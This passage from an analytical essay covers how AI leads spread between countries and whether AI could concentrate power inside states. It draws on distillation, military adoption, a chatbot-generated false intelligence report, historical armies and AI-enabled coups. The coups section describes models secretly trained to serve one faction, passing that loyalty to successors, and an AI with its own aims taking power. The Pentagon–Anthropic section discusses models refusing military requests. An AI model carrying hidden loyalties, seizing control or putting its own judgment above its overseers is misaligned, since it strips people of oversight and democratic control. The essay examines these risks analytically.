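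The lag also depends on when someone measures it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But that was the gap on the day GLM-5.2 came out, and the gap grows until the next open release. If a new open model came out every four months, each 3.4 months behind at release, the average lag would be 5.4 months.

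The general gap may have narrowed since the spring. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index in October, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Open models tend to do much better on public tests than on other tests, so one index is not enough to show that Moonshot had caught up with OpenAI.

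These figures exclude unreleased models. Suppose the measured gap is six months, and the leading developer has been using a better model privately for the last three. Its real lead is then nine months, unless its rivals also have better models they haven't released. If capability doubled every three months, the leader would be 8 times as capable as its rival instead of 4. Unreleased models matter most for military power, because a government might get access to them long before the public does.

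### How rivals catch up

Followers learn a great deal from what leaders publish. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer in an open paper, and nearly all of today's language models use that design. Chinese developers now publish much of their work too. Luong argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that free models and low prices attract users, whose improvements then attract more users. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

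Knowledge also spreads when experts change employers. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, left to lead AI research at the Chinese company ByteDance. Venice similarly gained French gunmaking skills when it hired Basilio della Scola.

AI can also spread through theft. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A finished model would be more valuable to a thief. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters, would fit on a portable hard drive if stored at one byte per parameter, though the thief would still need a lot of chips to run it.

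A follower can also train its model on the answers of a leader's model, a method called distillation. It sends the leader's model a huge number of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need to see the leader's model parameters. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of false accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers.

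Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, considers distillation a major reason why the American lead has shrunk. He notes that on a leaderboard based on users' preferences, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. He also cites Stanford researchers who spent $600 to get abilities similar to those of a model that had cost $82,000 to train. This example is misleading because the $600 covered only distillation, the last step of training. The researchers started with the $82,000 model, Meta's Llama, and used an OpenAI model's answers to teach it to follow instructions.

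Distillation also can't copy a model that only its developer can use, and it may miss abilities that appear only in outputs the developer blocks. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, which could be why Kimi K3 did so badly at attacking Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also links that result to distillation.

### Chips and secrecy

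Chips are the most important barrier. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, which can't yet make comparable ones in large numbers. The restrictions have not kept Chinese developers far behind. Eight months after GPT-5, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about equally capable. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI used about seven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. At the rates MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, better algorithms and improvements after training would cut the computing power needed by a factor of about four in eight months. Distillation could explain the rest of the difference, or the estimates could be wrong.

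But a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power might have a model almost as good and still be able to run only a tenth as many copies of it. That would limit how many analysts, programmers or hackers the model could replace. Export controls may therefore limit how much China can use AI more than they limit how good its best models are. They also depend on politics. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

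If AI became more valuable militarily, governments would probably first close the legal channels through which it spreads. They could classify research, stop key staff from moving abroad and delay the release of new models. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place staff inside the leading companies and get temporary exclusive use of breakthrough models, which would also delay distillation. China might tell its developers to stop publishing their weights.

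Theft would then become more important, because rivals would have more to steal and fewer other ways to get it. During the Second World War, American and British physicists stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed that the Americans and British were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. Spies supplied the details. Secrecy about AI would probably lengthen a lead considerably, but only if developers could also protect their models from foreign intelligence services. Developers have far less practice at this than governments do.

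### Ding's case for broad adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that being first to invent a general-purpose technology matters less than spreading it widely. Such technologies have many uses, keep improving and need other changes before they yield benefits.

Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. At first, factory owners replaced a steam engine with one big motor that drove all the machines through the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

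Ding thinks this pattern explains changes in economic leadership. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standard parts through many industries. Japan led in several kinds of electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding largely credits institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. There are only a few cases, and the United States had other advantages, including its size, but they are still good evidence that leading in the most exciting industry does not guarantee leading the world economy.

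Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power*. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect military power broadly, after a long delay, and partly through the civilian economy. Electricity changed communications, the control of naval guns and weapons factories over several decades, rather than giving one army a decisive weapon. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect AI to favour countries with a strong civilian AI industry. Horowitz also stresses the ability to change in his adoption-capacity theory, but he focuses on the armed force, while Ding and Dafoe consider the whole economy.

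If they are right, a lead of a few months in building models could easily disappear. Suppose one country gets a new kind of AI six months before its rival but takes five years to use it well, while the rival takes three. The rival will be using it well eighteen months sooner.

The main reply is that AI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI system can write the software that connects old databases, train staff and draft the paperwork. Suppose three of the five years go on software and planning, and two on buying equipment, testing it and getting approval. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, adoption would take 2.3 years, two of them spent on work that AI had not sped up. The rival could also use AI to speed up its own adoption, even if its models were six months older.

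Some uses of AI need hardly any reorganisation. An analyst can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, and an organisation may adopt AI this way long before it decides how to check the results.

### NATO, Iran and procurement

Armed forces adopted AI quickly in 2025 and 2026, at least by their own standards. NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. Maven combines data from many sources and helps officers follow events, find targets and plan operations. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) notes that NATO declared the system fully operational in August 2026, and that some 550 people had used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. The American project behind Maven had begun nine years earlier, in 2017. Exercises can't show how well the system would work against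 an enemy trying to deceive it.

The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, when they attacked Iran, hours after President Trump had announced that the government would stop using the company's tools. Commands around the world were using Claude by then. The American armed forces had evidently come to rely on a commercial model within a few years and could not stop using it immediately.

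The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* covers what it calls the first war in which the United States used AI at scale to select targets. It also relays a *Los Angeles Times* report on a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that its targeting systems did not share information with one another. A better model could not have used a note it never received. AI might help connect such systems once someone decides to connect them.

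American military officials disagree about what AI is for. A Pentagon official quoted in Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) wanted tools that speed up strikes by finding targets faster. Officials at Special Operations Command instead talked about giving troops more time to focus. Their commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, said in August that faster intelligence work had let his forces carry out some missions that would have been impossible years ago. But Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that he also warned that enemies with simple AI tools were making commanders doubt the digital information they receive.

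Procurement rules slow military adoption of AI. The Pentagon usually starts planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money, and software needs security approval before it can run on secret networks. These delays are a particular problem for AI because models become outdated quickly. If open-weight models are six months behind closed ones, a force that takes a year to approve a new closed model will start using it six months after an equally good model became free to download.

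The government has tried to move faster. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Klare 2026, *AI Goes to War*). Together the awards total less than a tenth of 1 per cent of one year's defence budget. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to speed up experiments with AI and remove bureaucratic obstacles.

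### The Chinese ship

Moving fast has its own risks. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, summarises CNN's account of what went wrong. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a formal report, which spread widely. Officials found the mistake on closer inspection, when troops were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in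 the air. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

Ten days later the Intercept published a longer article, Sam Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), which argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. The article relies on CNN for its account of the incident, so it does not confirm the story independently. CNN's account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon would not discuss the details. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and its sources did not make clear whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

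If the sources are right, an AI error nearly led the American military to board a Chinese ship by force. That would have been a serious act, but it would not necessarily have started a war, let alone a nuclear one. Nothing suggests that China knew about the plan at the time, so this was a near miss rather than a crisis between the two governments.

The incident is better evidence about adoption than about the chances of war. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools and have no common standard for checking the results. The analyst had started using AI easily, although the organisation had not adapted to it. One source said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Officials caught the mistake by slowing down, which would be harder in a war against an enemy that was also using AI.

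### Do institutions set the pace?

In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.

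The military evidence fits this fairly well. AI has become very good at attacking browsers, where a program can test whether an attack works. The chatbot failed when it guessed at a ship's cargo, because nobody can run a similar test on such a guess. Both the school strike and the ship incident involved the world's best-funded armed forces, which were using some of the world's best models.

The strongest evidence against their view comes from cyberattacks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Mozilla publishes the repaired code before it sends out the new version, and the model exploited that interval in six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who works this way does not have to retrain an army or wait for a budget, and benefits when the defenders'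 institutions are slow.

AI developers are another exception. They write their own software, can change their methods in weeks and have a strong incentive to try new models as soon as they exist. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is therefore unsurprising. War can also force institutions to change quickly, as it did in Ukraine, where both armies reorganised around drones in about two years.

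Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are probably right about most of what armed forces do, including intelligence, logistics and command. Their argument is much weaker for tasks that a small team can do on computers and check itself. A country that leads in AI might therefore gain a large advantage in cyberattack years before its army and navy learned to use the same models well.

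## Whether new weapons concentrate power inside a state

A lead in AI that is too short for a country to dominate others could still change who holds power at home. According to a common account of how democracy arose, cannon strengthened kings against their nobles, but rulers later had to share power with ordinary people because they needed so many of them to fight as infantry. If that account is right, AI that replaced soldiers could let rulers take that power back.

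### Cannon, kings and nobles

Before siege guns, a rebellious noble with a strong castle could often hold out until the king ran out of money. In 1464 Edward IV's guns forced the rebels in Bamburgh Castle to surrender, and it was probably the first English castle to fall to guns. In 1523 Franz von Sickingen, a German knight who had waged private wars for years, took refuge in his newly strengthened castle at Landstuhl. Heavy guns wrecked it in about a week, and he died of wounds from the siege.

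But the guns at Landstuhl belonged to three German princes, not to the Holy Roman Emperor. Cannon helped princes crush knights without giving the emperor control over the princes. In England, Parliament defeated Charles I in the 1640s, partly because it held London and could raise more money. French nobles were still leading armies against the crown around 1650, two centuries after royal guns had driven out the English, and Poland's nobles kept their power throughout. Cannon helped whoever could pay for them, often but not always the king.

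### Mass armies and political rights

The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that armoured horsemen suited aristocracies because they needed expensive equipment and long training. Guns made large numbers of ordinary foot soldiers valuable again, so rulers needed popular support. The essay suggests that smart weapons could reverse this, because robots may follow orders that people would refuse.

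One commenter objects that foot soldiers were challenging cavalry by about 1200 and had clearly succeeded by 1500, long before most of Europe had democracy. Another thinks skill mattered more than numbers. Athens gave political power to the heavy infantry its army depended on, whereas rulers could easily replace untrained peasants. This version of the theory is better because people who are easy to replace have little bargaining power, however many there are.

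*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compiles figures on the size of thirteen great powers' armed forces between 1600 and 2000. The table gives averages for years when the powers were at war.

| Century | Average size of forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

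Forces grew in every century, but the share of the population in uniform barely changed until it doubled in the twentieth. Onorato and colleagues credit railways. Earlier armies took most of their food from the land around them, so an army of millions would soon have starved. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, great powers at war had about 2 million more troops on average, and the share of their population that they mobilised was about 2 percentage points higher. After 1970, around the time modern cruise missiles arrived, the share fell by about the same amount. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army, made no significant difference.

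The evidence for railways is stronger than the evidence for missiles, although it relies heavily on the two world wars. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and replacing cruise missiles with nuclear weapons in the analysis gives similar results. The data therefore can't show which weapon made mass armies less useful.

The link between mass armies and voting is even weaker. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription to 1813 in Prussia and 1874 in Russia. But Prussia gave richer men more voting power until 1918, and Russia had no elected national parliament until 1906. In the United States, nearly all white men could vote by the 1850s, when the US army had fewer than 20,000 soldiers. Britain fits the theory better. In 1918, after two years of conscription, it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30.

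Democracies at war mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their people than other great powers, though their forces were not significantly larger. The higher rate may reflect people's greater willingness to fight for a government they helped to choose, so it doesn't show that people got the vote by fighting.

Rulers could also offer soldiers something other than votes. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue, in a paper summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), that governments with conscript armies provided more public services, took less for the ruling elite and promoted a shared national identity. If they are right, people who were no longer needed as soldiers could lose public services as well as political rights.

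The decline of mass armies has not ended democracy so far. The number of democracies rose for about three decades after the mid-1970s, while the great powers' armies were shrinking. But even a small modern army needs tens of thousands of willing people, and its government needs taxes from millions of workers.

### When people refuse

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers across Germany went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

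Refusal does not always work, because a ruler needs only enough willing people. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and other soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

### The Ottoman janissaries

Dependence on soldiers can also give them too much power. The janissaries were the Ottoman sultan's permanent infantry and early users of firearms. At first the sultan's officers took boys from Christian families for the corps, trained them as his slaves and forbade them to marry, so that they would have no other loyalties. By the seventeenth century janissaries were marrying, enrolling their sons and working as craftsmen and shopkeepers. The corps roughly tripled in size in the forty years to 1609.

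The janissaries were the strongest force in the capital, so a sultan who wanted to replace them first had to build another army without provoking them. In 1622 they suspected Osman II of planning to replace them, and they deposed and killed him. Selim III got further and trained more than 20,000 men in the European style. When the janissaries joined a revolt against him in 1807, he disbanded his new army in a failed attempt to save his throne.

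Mahmud II spent years preparing to confront the janissaries by putting loyal men in command, winning over the religious scholars and strengthening the artillery. When the janissaries revolted in June 1826, his gunners shelled their barracks, and he abolished the corps. Thousands died. The replacement army was still weak when Russia attacked two years later, and the empire lost the war.

The historian Baki Tezcan and others see the janissaries as a check on the sultans as well as an obstacle to reform, and they were probably both. They could protect the sultan's subjects by removing a tyrant, but they also used that power against reformers who threatened their pay and privileges.

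### Contractors and companies

Some rulers hired others to supply their armies. In 1625 the Bohemian nobleman Albrecht von Wallenstein offered to raise an army for Emperor Ferdinand II, largely on credit. His troops made occupied towns pay for their upkeep, and within a few years he commanded about 100,000 men. The German princes feared him and pressed Ferdinand into dismissing him in 1630. But Ferdinand needed him back after Gustavus Adolphus won at Breitenfeld, and Wallenstein led the imperial army at Lützen.

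Wallenstein then negotiated with the enemy on his own account, and in January 1634 he had his colonels sign a pledge of loyalty to him. Ferdinand secretly won over Wallenstein's leading generals. Most of the army abandoned him, and a group of officers had him killed in February. After the war the emperors kept a permanent army of their own.

Britain took much longer to absorb the East India Company, a trading company with a royal charter. The company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. It nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and had to accept some government supervision in return for a loan. Parliament put the company's political decisions under a board of ministers in 1784 and later took away its trading rights. After much of the company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, the Crown took over its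 territory and troops.

Both states won because each private force depended on something the state could take away. Wallenstein's officers could change sides, and the company needed Parliament to renew its charter and the Royal Navy to protect its routes. An army of machines that obeyed only its owner would have no officers for the state to win over.

### How AI could replace willing people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a few people or even one person might seize power without persuading anyone else to help. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

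The simplest way for a head of government to concentrate power is to insist that military and government AI obey him personally. He could present this as ordinary discipline, since soldiers also obey a chain of command. But soldiers are supposed to refuse clearly illegal orders, and sometimes do.

The loyalty could also be secret. Someone at an AI developer might train a model to serve their own interests while it appeared to work normally. If that model then helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Governments could rely on such systems for years before anyone found out.

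A small group might also have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. The group would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff, none of whom could resign or talk to a journalist.

A plot that needs fewer people is much easier to keep secret. Suppose each person involved independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. A plot of 1,000 people then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret, while a plot of ten has about a 90 per cent chance. Copies of a single AI model would not make independent choices, so if one helped with a plot, the rest probably would too.

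### Safeguards and objections

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree that AI must never help anyone seize power illegally, and to build this rule into the systems. They recommend that outside experts check models for hidden loyalties and that several independent groups have access to the most capable ones. Armed forces could buy AI from more than one developer, so that no single company's model controlled most of their weapons.

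*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by people as a separate danger from takeover by AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best models available to many parties. They also see an advantage in acting early, because leaders who don't yet know who will control the most powerful AI have more reason to accept limits on everyone.

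Wide access to advanced AI also helps criminals and hostile governments. A compromise would be to give legislatures, courts and independent auditors access to dangerous models without releasing them to the public. This would work only if those institutions had the staff and expertise to use them.

One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who seized power this way would have to trust the AI. They would have few human forces to control it with, so a system with its own aims could easily take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it would not make a coup any safer for everyone else.

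Another objection is that machines can't make people accept a government. In the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a commenter argues that no practical number of robots could protect mines and factories from a truly hostile population unless the rulers were willing to kill or expel it. The American experience in Iraq and Afghanistan supports this. But such rulers might need the population much less if robots also did most of the work. That would require an economy very different from today's, so popular resistance should remain a serious obstacle for some time.

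Armies are also far from able to do without people. Even in Ukraine, where drones do most of the killing, both sides need large numbers of soldiers to launch the drones and hold ground. AI could more easily replace the officials who read messages, search records and draw up lists of suspects, because that work needs no robots. A government could therefore gain much greater powers of surveillance long before it had a robot army.

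### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company or a government decides how armed forces use AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind.

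On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

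Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

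Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling would let the government punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expected the court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not decided by 20 November, so the September ruling still stood.

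The majority's fear is hard to reconcile with the facts in the California case. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contracts. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, had no access to the model once it was running on the government's secure systems, and had no technical means to enforce its terms.

A model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, and some of its behaviour is unpredictable. Two of the appeals judges stressed this at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

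Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract, but it could not control what the military did with a model it had already supplied. The Pentagon's position was stronger, mainly because it could buy from other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that those companies had never raised such concerns, and even Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. But the Pentagon was constrained too. It wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months during the changeover, and the government was still discussing work with the company's newer Mythos model in August.

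The dispute therefore suggests that governments can prevail over an AI company that openly refuses their demands, as long as the company has competitors. The government needed the company less than Ferdinand had needed Wallenstein, because it had alternatives. The dispute is much weaker evidence about a company whose model is far ahead of all others, or one that hides its intentions.

A government victory also removes one possible check on the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI that refuses to help anyone take power illegally, but Hegseth objected to any supplier having a "veto". Legislatures could set the limits instead of companies, which would be more democratic, but someone outside the armed forces would then have to check that the systems obeyed the law.

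### Stronger at home than abroad

A government that uses AI against another great power faces an opponent with its own AI, an army and perhaps nuclear weapons. The government's own citizens usually have none of these. Louis XIV's France had a similar imbalance. Its army, the largest in Europe, could not dominate the other great powers, but French nobles could no longer raise armies to challenge the king.

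Controlling a population also doesn't require the best AI. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180. A model a year behind the best could do much of the reading and sorting those staff did. The spread of AI makes it harder for one country to dominate the others, but it gives more governments the means to watch their own people.

Surveillance alone may not keep a government in power. The East German police knew a great deal about the protesters of 1989, but when about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, the authorities did not use force to stop them. The danger would be much greater if AI could carry out orders to use force as well as identify targets.

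Attempts to gain an advantage abroad could make a concentration of power at home more likely. A government that fears a foreign rival has reason to classify its best models, put them under one authority and limit how many people understand them. Those measures might add months to its lead, but they would also help anyone inside the government who wanted to use the models against its institutions.
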